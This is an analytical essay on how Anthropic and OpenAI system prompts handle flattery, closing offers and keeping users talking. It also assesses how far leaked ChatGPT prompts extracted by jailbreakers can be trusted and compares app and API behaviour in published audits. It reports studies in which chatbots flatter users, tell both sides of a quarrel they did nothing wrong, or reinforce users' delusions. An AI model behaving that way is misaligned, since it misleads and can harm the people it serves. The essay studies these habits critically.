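In autumn 2025, Anthropic dropped the flattery rule when a new model arrived but kept it for older models. One would expect this if training had made the rule unnecessary for the new model while older models still needed it. If Anthropic had turned against the rule itself, it could also have removed it from the Opus 4.1 prompt, since it can change several prompts together. Willison (2025) noted that a new line about rude users in the Opus 4.5 prompt was also added to the Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts that November.

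The flattery rule may have stayed in the Opus 4.1 prompt through neglect, which would weaken this argument. The archived Opus 4.1 prompt still contains an older address for Anthropic's help pages, while the Sonnet 4.5 prompt has the new one, so perhaps nobody had looked at the Opus 4.1 prompt for some time.

The direct test is to run Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 without a system prompt. If Sonnet 4 often opens with a compliment and Sonnet 4.5 rarely does, training probably made the difference. Vennemeyer and colleagues still found excess praise in replies from the later Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic may have removed only the opening compliments.

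A developer might also remove a rule because it does harm. If a user asks, "Is this a good way to teach fractions?" and it is, the natural reply begins by saying so. An instruction never to start by calling an idea good gets in the way of that honest answer.

Anthropic seems to have had this kind of trouble with bullet points. Breunig complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 pack curt points into dense paragraphs, like bulleted lists without the bullets. He blames this partly on an instruction that discouraged bullets without giving a reason. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic loosened the instruction and explained that formatting can seem too formal in a personal chat. If the flattery rule had caused similar trouble, one might expect Anthropic to have replaced it with a gentler version. The first Sonnet 4.5 prompt has no such version, which counts a little against this explanation.

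Anthropic may instead have moved the rule to a part of the prompt that it does not publish. Willison found what looks like an example of such a move in Fable 5.1. The Fable 5 prompt had told Claude that it could end an abusive conversation after giving one warning, but the published Fable 5.1 prompt did not include that instruction. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described a detailed procedure and attributed it to a separate block of instructions that Anthropic adds when the feature is switched on. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, but this one described steps that were not in the published prompt.

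Anthropic could have moved the flattery rule into another set of instructions instead of abandoning it. The Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts, which drop the rule, are the first in the company's archive to mention reminders attached to users' messages in long conversations, because Claude may forget its instructions. The reminders would be an obvious place for a rule about how to begin a reply, which a model might forget after fifty messages. The archive does not give their wording, so it does not show whether they contained the rule.

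Critics will suspect that Anthropic dropped the rule because it reduced usage. People may have found Claude cold without the compliments and gone elsewhere. Only Anthropic's own product tests could show this directly. But if Anthropic had been looking for rules that reduce usage, the limit on questions would have been a more likely one to remove, since a question at the end of a reply prompts users to send another message and a compliment at the start does not. That limit was still in the Sonnet 4.5 prompt.

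Anthropic may have deleted some rules for reasons unrelated to their content. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, the company shortened the programming tool's prompt because of the Fable 5 models. Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic said that these models "want a smaller system prompt" and that the company now prefers giving them context to flat prohibitions. This could explain some of the 2026 deletions, though Claude Code is a different product from the chat app, but not what happened to the flattery rule in 2025, before those models existed.

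### Questions that Anthropic limited and offers that it required

Anthropic's limit on questions has lasted longer than any of its rules on praise. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that Claude "doesn't always end its responses with a question" and should ask only the most relevant follow-up. For Sonnet 3.7 it added that the question should be short. The Claude 4 and Sonnet 4.5 prompts had a similar limit of one question per reply, which was still in the Opus 5 prompt in November 2026.

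A line that lasts two years doesn't fit the hotfix account well. Perhaps every new Claude asks too many questions and Anthropic has never managed to train this out. Or perhaps Anthropic regards the line as part of the app's design, like the instruction to use few emojis, rather than as a temporary repair. Either way, Anthropic has repeatedly chosen to restrain a habit that would tend to lengthen conversations.

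Anthropic's rule still allows a reply to end with one offer. While testing Fable 5.1, Willison asked for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog on it, a request that Anthropic uses as an example in the prompt. In the example, Claude declines to draw Sonic, proposes a skateboarding axolotl and draws it. Fable 5.1 did the same almost word for word, but then offered to add the child's name or age or change the colours, which is not in the example. This is a single reply, but it suggests that the model tends to make offers without being told to.

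In other cases Anthropic told Claude to offer more detail. In the first prompts for Sonnet 3.5, it told Claude generally to give a short answer and offer to elaborate. After writing code, Claude was to ask whether the user wanted an explanation, and to explain the code only if they did. Anthropic dropped the instruction about code from the Sonnet 3.5 prompts of October 2024, restored it for Sonnet 3.7, and dropped it again for Claude 4.

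The written instruction shows that Anthropic intended these offers, so there is no need to infer it from the model's behaviour. The motive appears to have been brevity. The offer spares people who can read the code a long explanation, and anyone else can get one by saying yes. A company that wanted longer conversations might write the same instruction, but it would be less likely to also ask for concise answers.

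Claude 4's prompt had a stranger instruction of this kind. If a person seemed to have bad intentions, particularly towards vulnerable people, Claude was to decline briefly and then ask whether it could help with anything else. The question was more likely meant as a polite way to end a refusal than as an attempt to win that person's loyalty.

Anthropic has also removed an instruction that wasted users' time. Breunig reports that Sonnet 3.7 was told to offer a web search when one might help but the need wasn't obvious. Anthropic told Claude 4 to search immediately for anything time-sensitive. Under the old rule, a user who wanted yesterday's football score might have had to send a second message to accept the offer. A company that wanted users to send more messages would have had a reason to keep that rule, although Breunig thinks Anthropic was mainly responding to people's growing use of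 Claude as a search engine.

It would be misleading to generalize from these changes about what Anthropic wanted from closing offers. Anthropic asked the model to offer to explain code, later dropped the offer to search, and let the model decide on most other offers as long as it asked only one question.

### Letting people leave

In 2026 Anthropic's prompts also had rules that dealt openly with keeping people in conversation. In all three Opus 5 prompts, for example, Anthropic says that Claude respects a user's wish to stop and "doesn't ask them to stay or try to elicit another turn". This rule probably goes back to Opus 4.7, released in April 2026.

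The Fable 5 prompt, from June 2026, went further. In a passage that Breunig quotes, Anthropic told Claude not to make people depend on it too much or encourage them to prolong the conversation. Claude was never to thank people merely for reaching out, ask them to keep talking, or say it wanted them to, and it was to avoid repeating that it was willing to continue. The passage directly followed instructions about crisis helplines, so Anthropic was presumably thinking mainly of people in distress.

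The Opus 5 rule applies once someone has indicated that they want to go, while the Fable 5 passage applied throughout the conversation. It therefore also covered a lonely person who had no plans to leave and might have stayed all night if Claude had kept inviting them to.

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date the launch of Fable 5.1 to 1 September, and the new prompt no longer contained the passage. Breunig worked from a copy in a collection of leaked prompts, but Willison found the same deletion by comparing the published versions.

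Breunig called the removal "an interesting deletion" and said he would love to see the data behind it. His best-case explanation was that the passage had led Claude to end conversations abruptly when it shouldn't have, and his worst-case explanation was that it had reduced use and retention (the share of users who come back).

The most charitable explanation for removing the rule is that it could leave people feeling dismissed. For example, someone might write late at night that they have told nobody else about their divorce. Claude would give sensible advice and mention a helpline, but the rule would stop it from thanking them for confiding in it or saying they can keep talking. The least charitable explanation is that a product test found that users with the passage in their prompt sent fewer messages or cancelled more subscriptions than users without it.

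Anthropic may have trained Fable 5.1 not to cling to people and then removed a passage it no longer needed. Breunig leaves out this explanation, though his own account of hotfixes suggests it. Anthropic may also have been simplifying the prompt. Breunig found that it had replaced detailed advice on how many searches to run with a single sentence. But it was not cutting everything, since it also added long new rules on song lyrics and cartoon characters to Fable 5.1's prompt.

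It seems less likely that Anthropic moved this passage to an unpublished block than that it moved the flattery rule to one. Breunig describes the passage as deleted, even though his copy includes instructions from outside the core prompt, on web search and sensitive personal information. Anthropic could still have put the passage in the reminders for long conversations, where it would make some sense.

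The Opus 5 prompt of 24 July already lacked the passage, so the reason for leaving it out was probably not a problem that Anthropic discovered in Fable 5 during August. For more than five weeks, only users of Fable 5 had the passage in their prompt. Anthropic could have compared them with users of Opus 5 before deciding about Fable 5.1, though the models differ in so many ways that the comparison would have been poor.

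Outsiders could make a better comparison by sending the same messages to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, each with and without the passage, and counting how often the model thanks people or invites them to keep talking. If Fable 5.1 seldom does either without the passage, training is the best explanation. If it often does, Anthropic removed a rule that still affected the model's behavior, and one of Breunig's cases becomes more likely.

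Knowing which conversations the invitations return in would help decide between those cases. In the best case, Claude would become warmer in painful conversations but change little when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet. Anthropic would also keep telling Claude to let people leave, since that rule doesn't make Claude cold. If the motive was usage, Anthropic would have no reason to limit the invitations to people in distress, and it might also drop the rule about leaving.

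That rule was still in the Opus 5 prompt on 9 November 2026, by which time Fable 5.2 had replaced Fable 5.1 as Anthropic's current Fable model. The deleted passage had not come back to Opus 5. Anthropic had not overlooked that section of the prompt, because by 30 October it had added two instructions there, one of them against echoing people's distress in a way that makes it worse. This fits the best case somewhat better than the worst, but a company worried about retention could also have kept the rule about leaving, which affects only people who are already leaving.

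Even Anthropic's internal data might not clearly separate the two cases. If Claude dismissed people abruptly, some of them would have stopped using it, so the harm to users would have shown up as a fall in retention. It would then matter whether Anthropic also read the conversations, and whether it would have restored the passage if users had been better off with it but less likely to return.

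## Leaked prompts: the rules reported from ChatGPT and how far leaks can be trusted

OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's system prompts, so outsiders know them only from copies that users say they extracted from the chatbot. These copies are harder to trust than the prompts Anthropic publishes, but one of them bans ending a reply with an offer of further help much more explicitly than any of Anthropic's published prompts do.

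### GPT-4o in April 2025

When OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's prompt to curb GPT-4o's flattery, both versions leaked. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) sets them side by side. Willison got them from elder_plinius, a well-known jailbreaker (someone who gets chatbots to break their rules).

In the old prompt, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences and to try to "match the user's vibe". In the new one, it told the model to be direct, warm but honest, and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

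OpenAI said that the line about vibes did not cause the flattery, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had blamed the system message, and Willison at first introduced the old text as the prompt behind the problem, then added a correction. The new wording was a stopgap while OpenAI restored the earlier model. The two versions therefore show what OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to stop doing that week, but they are weak evidence of what caused the flattery.

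### The ban on closing offers in GPT-5's prompt

*GPT-5 System Prompt*, a blog post that also credits elder_plinius, reproduces a ChatGPT prompt dated 7 August 2025. The instruction "Do not end with opt-in questions or hedging closers" appears near the top, followed by seven forbidden phrases, including "shall I", "if you want, I can" and "would you like me to".

The next lines instead allow ChatGPT to ask one clarifying question if it has to, at the start of the reply and not at the end. They also include the instruction "If the next step is obvious, do it." In the sample bad reply, ChatGPT offers to write some playful examples, while in the good reply it gives three without asking.

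These lines suggest that whoever wrote the ban mainly wanted ChatGPT to finish the job. Suppose 100 people ask for a packing list, and 90 of them would also like it sorted by bag. If ChatGPT offers to sort it, those 90 have to send another message. If it sorts the list unasked, ten people get something they didn't want. The word "obvious" fits this case well. If only ten people wanted the list sorted, sorting it unasked would give 90 people something they didn't want. In that case ChatGPT is supposed to leave the step out, and the ten have to think of it themselves.

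A prompt meant to protect people from a chatbot that tries to keep them talking would probably include other rules, such as Anthropic's rule about respecting a user's wish to stop. The GPT-5 prompt has no such rule, and nothing about lonely users or people who talk to ChatGPT all night. Its list of seven phrases also wouldn't cover the worst closing lines, because a chatbot can promise a "life changing hack" without using any phrase on the list.

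Finishing the job shortens conversations, whatever the motive, so a developer who wanted as many messages as possible would not have written this ban. But a company can also want people to come back tomorrow, and a chatbot that does the work without fuss may be the best way to bring them back. The ban is evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI wanted these particular offers, but it doesn't show how much the company cared about engagement in general.

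ChatGPT can schedule reminders and daily news summaries, which would bring people back every morning, but the same prompt also tells it to lean towards not suggesting them. The suggested wording for offering a reminder, "I can remind you tomorrow, if you'd like", is very close to a phrase that the ban forbids. Different people may have written the two passages without comparing them.

The prompt is much less restrictive about compliments. It has no rule against flattery, although OpenAI had added one for GPT-4o less than four months earlier. It describes ChatGPT as "an insightful, encouraging assistant" with "genuine enthusiasm", and instructs it to build the user's confidence. Encouragement need not involve praise, but "Great question!" is one of the easiest ways to sound encouraging. OpenAI may have wanted an encouraging manner without wanting the compliments it tends to produce.

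### Prompts that ask for more conversation

OpenAI has also written instructions meant to lengthen a conversation. In July 2025 it introduced study mode, a ChatGPT feature for learners, and said it ran on custom instructions written with teachers and other education experts. Willison quotes parts of the prompt in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. ChatGPT must guide users with questions, hints and small steps, always know the next step, and "aim for a good back-and-forth". Above all, it must not do the user's work for them.

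OpenAI plainly wanted these conversations to continue, and clearly for the sake of teaching, since a student who gets the answer at once learns less than one who works toward it over additional messages.

A company that wanted people to become attached to a companion character could be just as direct. It could tell the model to say that it adores the user, to sulk when they mention other friends, and to beg them not to log off. An authentic prompt like that would show that the company intended the attachment. The GPT-5 prompt contains no such instructions, though a company can also make a model clingy through training.

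A later ChatGPT prompt comes closer to telling the model to prolong conversations. Zei33 (2026), in *ChatGPT 5 System Prompt A*, posted a copy dated 27 September 2025 that ends by describing a "nerdy, playful and wise" mentor who should limit phrases such as "great question" and end with a question only to clear something up. Otherwise, the mentor should close by "broadening the context of the discussion to areas of continuation".

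So the writer disliked closing questions but still wanted replies to leave something to talk about. That may suit a mentor meant to be endlessly curious. A model can follow a ban on offers and still invite another message in this way, so the ban is only partial evidence about engagement. The description seems to be for an optional personality, so it may not have applied to most users.

### What happened to the ban

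The ban seems to have been moved or removed within three weeks. In the 7 August copy, it comes shortly after a rule about song lyrics and the description of the encouraging assistant. In God of Prompt's *ChatGPT System Prompt* (2025), dated 24 August, the song-lyrics rule comes right before an instruction about what ChatGPT should say if asked which model it is.

OpenAI may have dropped the ban or moved it. The copies that Zei33 posted make a move plausible. *ChatGPT 5 System Prompt A*, *ChatGPT 5 System Prompt B* and *ChatGPT 5 System Prompt C* (Zei33, 2026) all open in the same way as the 24 August copy. In *ChatGPT 5 System Prompt A*, the rules about tone and endings come at the very end, after all the tool descriptions. OpenAI may have moved the instructions on ChatGPT's manner from the opening to a separate block, perhaps so that users could choose between personalities.

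Another copy, which circulated anonymously and is dated 17 September 2025, combines the April wording against flattery with an instruction to ask one general follow-up question "when natural". If it is authentic, OpenAI was asking for follow-up questions in one ChatGPT prompt about six weeks after banning closing offers in another. The two prompts may have belonged to different models, but it would be wrong to treat the August ban as OpenAI's settled policy.

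*GPT-5.2 Thinking*, a guide to a prompt dated 1 March 2026, lists a rule against praising questions with "Great question" or anything similar. The rule appears only in the guide's summary, not in the passage it quotes, so the wording may not be OpenAI's. The quoted passage instructs ChatGPT to hand over whatever it has managed to do on long and difficult tasks, because a partial answer is much better than "weaseling out by asking a clarifying question". The aim is the same as in August 2025, though the language is harsher, and it supports the view that OpenAI disliked questions mainly when they replaced work.

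*GPT-5.3 Instant* quotes a prompt dated 4 March 2026 with a much milder rule, "Ask follow-up questions only when appropriate." The quotation is an excerpt, so the prompt could have contained a stricter rule elsewhere. OpenAI was evidently still concerned with the issue later, since it advertised GPT-5.5 Instant partly by saying it "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions".

The available wording ends there. Context Awesome's *system_prompts_leaks* lists a prompt for ChatGPT with GPT-6 Astra in a large collection in October 2026. If that prompt still limits closing offers, OpenAI has needed such a rule for more than a year, longer than a hotfix would usually last.

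### Invented, partial and planted text

A language model asked for its instructions may make some up, summarise the real ones, leave parts out or mix in other text. Çıtak (2025), in *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak*, reported that OpenAI had not confirmed the August text, and that Hacker News users doubted whether it was authentic and whether others could reproduce it. Some suspected a decoy, meaning false text that a company plants for people trying to extract the prompt.

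Several copies of the August prompt exist. siddh's *chatgpt* includes one dated 8 August with the same ban. Awesome Gemini Prompts' *GPT-5 System Prompt* (2025), taken from Reddit, describes the encouraging assistant in the same words except for tiny differences, such as "You are" for "You're". The 7 August copy also begins with a technical header that siddh's lacks.

Matching copies are good evidence that ChatGPT didn't make up the instructions, because it is unlikely to invent the same odd phrase, "hedging closers", for two people. But they don't help rule out a decoy. Let g be the chance that ChatGPT repeats a fixed text accurately when a user extracts it. The chance that k independent users all get that text is gᵏ, whether it is the real prompt or a decoy that everyone receives.

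There are other reasons to doubt the decoy theory. A model will tend to follow a decoy in its prompt, which makes the decoy a real instruction. A company could avoid this by having separate software substitute a false prompt, but a dull rule about closing questions would be a strange thing to plant.

Matching copies are also stronger evidence if they were obtained independently, but often nobody knows whether they were. People repost each other's finds. The August blog post and the GPT-4o comparison both relied on elder_plinius, who also runs one of the big collections. Earlier copies can also contaminate later ones. In July 2025 Willison discussed prompt text that a user had obtained from Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of xAI's chatbot, and noted that the chatbot might have searched the web and found the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4. For the same reason, a copy of the August prompt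 that matched the others would be stronger evidence if it came from August 2025 than if somebody obtained it now.

Asking a chatbot to confirm a leaked text is a poor check, because chatbots readily agree with what people show them. Asking for a detail that the question does not reveal works better. Willison tried this with a prompt that another user said he had obtained from GPT-5 through the API. The leaked text set "oververbosity" to 3 out of 10. When Willison asked GPT-5 about the setting without mentioning a number, it answered about 3 out of 10. He still described the leak as unconfirmed, though probably accurate.

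He had stronger evidence for the study mode prompt. He tried several approaches and got the same text each time, and OpenAI had already announced that the feature ran on written instructions. No comparable announcement supports the August ban.

A copy can be missing parts even when the rest is accurate. In Zei33's first copy, the section on searching files breaks off with a remark that the full rules were in the original message, which reads like a model summarising. The description of the mentor is more detailed, but it repeats one instruction in slightly different words, which could be OpenAI's mistake or the model's.

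Two authentic copies can also differ because the prompt can vary with the model, the subscription, the features a person has switched on and any test group OpenAI has put them in. Zei33's copy, for example, includes tools for reading a Google calendar, contacts and email, which the August copy doesn't have. Çıtak argues that the idea of a single official prompt contradicts OpenAI's description of GPT-5 as a system that routes each message to a suitable model. It does, but this is weak evidence that the leak was false, because a system with several models can have several prompts, and the August copy could be one of them.

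Another fairly weak reason some people had for doubting the August prompt was that their own ChatGPT kept making offers. Models often fail to follow their instructions, and OpenAI would have had no reason to ban the offers if they had been rare.

### Comparing leaked and published prompts

In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) made the largest comparison discussed here. They merged four public collections into a set of 407 prompts from 62 vendors. Anthropic had officially published 31 of these, and the other 376 were leaked or reconstructed. They found 29 groups of near-duplicates and estimated that the set contained 370 different documents. For 341 of the 407 files, there was no near-duplicate to check them against.

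They then split each prompt into paragraph-sized blocks and had a program sort the blocks by function, according to the words in them.

| Function | Share of words |
|---|---|
| Tools and technical procedures | 58.0% |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety policy | 5.4% |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% |
| Legal matters | 2.1% |
| Protection against planted instructions | 0.2% |
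| Other | 11.7% |

Patsakis and colleagues conclude that people should read a leaked prompt more like a configuration file than a statement of values. The GPT-5 prompt fits this description. Its rule on closing offers takes up a few lines, followed by pages about calendars, charts and file searches. The rule is closer to a formatting instruction than a promise to users.

The sorting program was crude. In a check on 48 blocks, it sorted 35 correctly (73%), but only four of six in each of the tools and safety policy categories. The researchers also scored this check automatically, without independent human coders, and they describe all the figures as directional. Word counts are also a poor measure of importance. The researchers note that one sentence can be decisive, and a one-line instruction to keep people talking would barely affect the figures in the table.

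Their program also flagged 85 files that contained both an instruction to ask clarifying questions and one not to ask. They warn that this doesn't prove a contradiction. In the GPT-5 prompt, for instance, ChatGPT must ask when it is unsure whether a user wants it to remember something, which is compatible with a ban on closing offers.

The most useful part of the study for judging authenticity compares Anthropic's official prompts with leaked copies for the same five models. It measures containment, the percentage of five-word sequences in the official text that also appear verbatim in the leaked one.

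| Model | Official words | Leaked words | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Mean | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

Sonnet 4.6 lowers the mean to 76%. The other four leaks contain most of the official text, with an average of 86%. Containment also understates how closely the texts agree, because changing one word can break up to five of the sequences. Altering about one word in 20 would be enough to bring containment down to 76%, and altering about one in eight could explain the Sonnet 4.6 result. That leak might also come from a different revision of the prompt, since Anthropic sometimes changes a model's prompt after release.

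This is encouraging for leaks in general, but it doesn't verify the other 17,000 or so words in each copy. The accurate part makes the rest more credible, although somebody could have pasted the published text into an unreliable copy. The collections contained no similar official archive from any other company, so the comparison covers only Anthropic, and OpenAI's leaks may be better or worse.

The additional words also change what a prompt appears to emphasize. In the official texts, safety policy averages 34.5% of the words and tools 17.1%. In the leaks, safety falls to 8.9% and tools rise to 57.2%. The leaks still contain more safety text, since 8.9% of 20,215 words is more than 34.5% of 3,080. The percentages differ because Anthropic leaves most of the technical material unpublished. When Fable 5.1 described its unpublished instructions to Willison, it listed blocks on memory, past chats,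 web search and creating files, which closely matches the leaks.

The prompts a developer publishes may omit important lines. In July 2025 xAI blamed antisemitic replies from Grok on several lines in its system prompt, including one about not being afraid to offend the politically correct. Willison reports that this text was missing from xAI's published prompt history.

Patsakis and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about tracing a rule through successive leaks. Between one official Claude Sonnet prompt and the next, Anthropic added or removed 1,319 words on average. In a series of leaked Claude prompts over a similar period, the average change was 15,049 words. The leaks are longer, which explains some of the difference, but much of the apparent change may come from how people obtained and copied the text. Leaked ChatGPT prompts changed by 9,632 words on average, so the absence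 of OpenAI's ban from a later copy is poor evidence that OpenAI deleted it.

### How much a leaked rule should count

A leaked rule has one clear advantage over a published one. Anthropic may have written its published rules partly to look responsible, but OpenAI had no such reason to ban ChatGPT from ending replies with offers if it meant only the model to read that rule.

ChatGPT's prompts leak so regularly that OpenAI must expect people to read them, which reduces this advantage. Willison remarked in July 2025 that the company mostly didn't seem to try to prevent the leaks. The style of a line still gives some indication of whether it was written with the public in mind. The GPT-4o wording of April 2025 refers to honesty that "best represents OpenAI and its values", which would suit a press statement. "If the next step is obvious, do it" reads more like one colleague correcting another.

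Doubts about authenticity weaken the evidence in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose a false copy says nothing about what the company wants. If q is the probability that a copy is authentic, then

P(H | copy) = q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H)

In the earlier example with invented numbers, finding a real instruction lowered the probability that the company intended the habit from 33% to 5%. If the leaked copy has an 80% chance of being authentic, the probability falls only to 11%. If the chance is 50%, it falls only to 19%.

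An 80% probability that the August ban is genuine seems reasonable, perhaps a little low. Its wording is peculiar and appears in at least two copies with different dates, and nobody had an obvious reason to invent such a dull rule. Even at 50%, the leak should make a critic noticeably less confident that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to end its replies with "Would you like me to...?"

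## Comparing the consumer app with the API

A system prompt shows what a company asked its model to do, but not how the model would behave without those instructions. One can find out by sending the same questions to the company's app and its API. Anthropic's updates to its app prompts do not apply to the API, so if Claude compliments people through the API but not in the app, something in the app is probably removing the compliments, and if the reverse is true, something in the app is probably adding them.

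### Four possible results

If a model opens with compliments in both the consumer app and the API, training most likely produced the habit, and the app's system prompt either doesn't address it or fails to stop it. A company with no rule against compliments may have intended or tolerated them, but one whose rule fails has at least tried to stop them. The compliments could also have separate causes, such as an instruction to be encouraging in the app's prompt and a chatty prompt written by the person testing the API.

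Finding compliments in the API's replies but not in the app's suggests that the company suppressed them in its own product. A company that planned to hold people's attention by flattering them would be unlikely to do that, because the people whose attention it wants are mostly in the app. But the same difference would appear if the app already ran a newer model that no longer gave such compliments, or if the tester's account was set to give brisk replies.

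The critics' strongest evidence would be a habit that appears only in the app. If the bare model rarely offers further help but the app constantly does, someone added something that causes the offers. That addition may not be an instruction to make them. A prompt line asking for warmth can produce unrequested compliments, and one asking for short answers leaves more to offer afterwards. The app may also run a version of the model that the company trained separately for chat, in which case the prompt is the wrong place to look for the intention.

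If the model flatters users in neither the app nor the API, the company may have trained the habit out, or the model may never have had it. A rule against flattery would then be preventive, or left over from an older model. The test questions may also have been unlikely to prompt flattery, as a question about the boiling point of water would be. The test should therefore include questions that tend to prompt it, such as requests for feedback on a business plan.

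### A test with three arms

In a sound test, a researcher sends each question by three routes at about the same time: the bare API with no system prompt, the API with the app's published prompt, and the app itself. Each question starts a new conversation. Graders apply a definition of opening praise that the researcher wrote beforehand, without knowing which route each reply came from.

| Arm | Replies | Replies with opener praise | Share |
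|---|---|---|---|
| Bare API | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| API with the published prompt | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| App | 200 | 20 | 10% |

The rate in the app is 30 percentage points lower than in the bare API. Chance alone can shift such a figure by several points, so the researcher calculates a 95% interval, a range that would contain the true gap in about 95% of repeated tests:

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.30 ± 0.08

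The gap is therefore probably between 22 and 38 points. The published prompt accounts for 25 of the estimated 30 points. The other 5 could come from something else in the app or from chance, since the interval for that difference runs from about −1.5 to 11.5. The researcher would need nearly 700 questions per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

The middle arm matters because it shows how much of the gap between the bare API and the app the published prompt explains. If the model had complimented users in 38% of replies with that prompt, the gap would still be 30 points, but the prompt would explain only 2 of them, and critics could fairly ask what caused the other 28.

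The published prompt also contains much more than the rule against compliments. A fourth arm could use the same prompt without that rule. If the rate there were 35%, the rule would account for 20 of the 25 points and the rest of the prompt for 5.

One could reasonably conclude from results like these that whoever runs the app did not want the compliments and largely got rid of them. But the model's training would still produce them in two replies out of five. The company might be tolerating that, or might not have had time to train a new model.

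### Small tests by hand

When Claude 4 came out, Willison used the API to ask Claude Opus 4, without a system prompt, what model it was. The reply gave the model's name and maker, and ended with a question about whether he wanted to know anything about its capabilities or "how I can assist you". So the model could end a reply this way without any instruction from the app.

It is only one reply, though, and a question about a chatbot's identity is more likely to get that ending than a question about eggs. Willison did not print the app's answer to the same question, which might have ended the same way, since the app's prompt allowed one question per reply.

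Willison came closer to a three-arm test with the old line about classic puzzles, which Anthropic had dropped for Claude 4. He gave Claude Sonnet 4 a well-known riddle altered to state outright that the surgeon is the boy's father. The model answered that the boy must have two fathers, both in the app and through the API with no system prompt. It still failed when Willison restored the old line in the API.

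So Anthropic had dropped the instruction while the fault remained, and at least for this riddle, keeping it would not have helped. This is weak evidence against the idea that a deleted rule usually means training has fixed the problem.

### Audits of apps and APIs

The closest published equivalent of the three-arm test comes from Stanford University. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the nearest matching models in the API. They ran nine tests five times each between March and May 2026, using new accounts with memory switched off and a new chat for every question.

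One test measures moral sycophancy with 100 pairs of posts adapted from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel. Readers had judged that the writer of each original post was not at fault. The other post in the pair reverses the perspective so that the writer is in the wrong. A model is sycophantic on a pair if it tells both writers that they did nothing wrong.

On average, the models did this for 20.9% of pairs through the API and 32.8% in the app. For five of the systems, Wang and colleagues also ran the API with a publicly circulating copy of the app's system prompt. The table shows the share of pairs on which each system was sycophantic.

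| System | Bare API | API with circulated prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32.4% | 43.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 15.2% | 26.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 24.1% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8% | 12.0% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14.2% | 44.1% | 33.2% |

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, adding the circulated system prompt to the API roughly reproduced the app's behaviour, and the remaining difference could be chance. For Claude Opus 4.6, adding the prompt made the model much less sycophantic, yet the app was more sycophantic than the bare API. Someone who had compared only the app with the bare API might have blamed Anthropic's instructions, even though the circulated text reduced sycophancy. Unless that text was badly out of date, something else in the app outweighed its effect.

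In six of the seven systems the app was more sycophantic than the API, as one would expect if companies wanted their apps to please people. But the apps also did worse at things no company wants its chatbot to get wrong. Accuracy across all nine tests was 3.4 points lower in the apps, and even on grade-school arithmetic it fell from 98.7% in the API to 97.0% in the apps. A different model version, or less computing time per answer, could have lowered all the scores together. This may not explain everything, since the gap on moral sycophancy was more than twice as large as on any other test. However, most of the other tests were so easy for these models that even a weaker version would have got nearly everything right.

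A Princeton audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), came closer to measuring compliments. The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half in ChatGPT. Another language model played a trusting user drawn to conspiracy theories, grand ideas or signs in random everyday events. Two research assistants marked each reply for "overt praise or sycophancy", among other things, and rated each instance from 1 to 3.

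GPT-4o averaged 1.98 points of praise or sycophancy per reply through the API and 1.66 in ChatGPT, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-5 scored 0.77 through the API and 0.78 in ChatGPT. The assistants who rated the replies often disagreed about what counted as praise or sycophancy, with a correlation of only 0.21 between their ratings, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference. Other behaviour differed much more. For example, GPT-4o's score for reinforcing delusions was 6.59 through the API and 3.57 in ChatGPT.

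Kirgis and colleagues did not separate praise at the start of a reply from praise elsewhere in it. They quote a conversation in which GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about vaccines and then a fake official denial, but they did not count such offers.

Other audits have compared the two routes on different matters. For *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT in October 2025. GPT-4o, used as a judge, flagged signs of content moderation in 18% of replies on each website, compared with 9% through Gemini's API and 13% through OpenAI's. The API requests included a short system prompt, and the researchers pasted the same words into the message box on the websites.

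The Decoder describes a German study of more than 24,000 ChatGPT answers about news, in which the API relied more on encyclopedias and niche sites than the website did. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found a similar shift for product recommendations, with ChatGPT's app relying mostly on editorial and review sites and the API leaning towards manufacturers and brands. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), the chat app cited 356 different sources on a test of social bias and the API cited 179. Seven models appeared less hostile on psychological questionnaires through the API, according to *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026). In 2024, a journalist at Proof News asked Claude whether climate change was a hoax. Through the API, it claimed there were reasonable arguments on multiple sides, while Anthropic's own chatbot firmly rejected the idea.

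None of these audits counted flattering openers or closing offers. Their results make it likely that an app and an API will differ in these habits too, but don't show which would use them more often.

### What else could cause a difference

Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the app and the API ran the same version of each model. This matters because two versions can differ by more than the average gap between the app and the API. On the test of moral sycophancy, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Instant differed by 14.4 points through the API alone.

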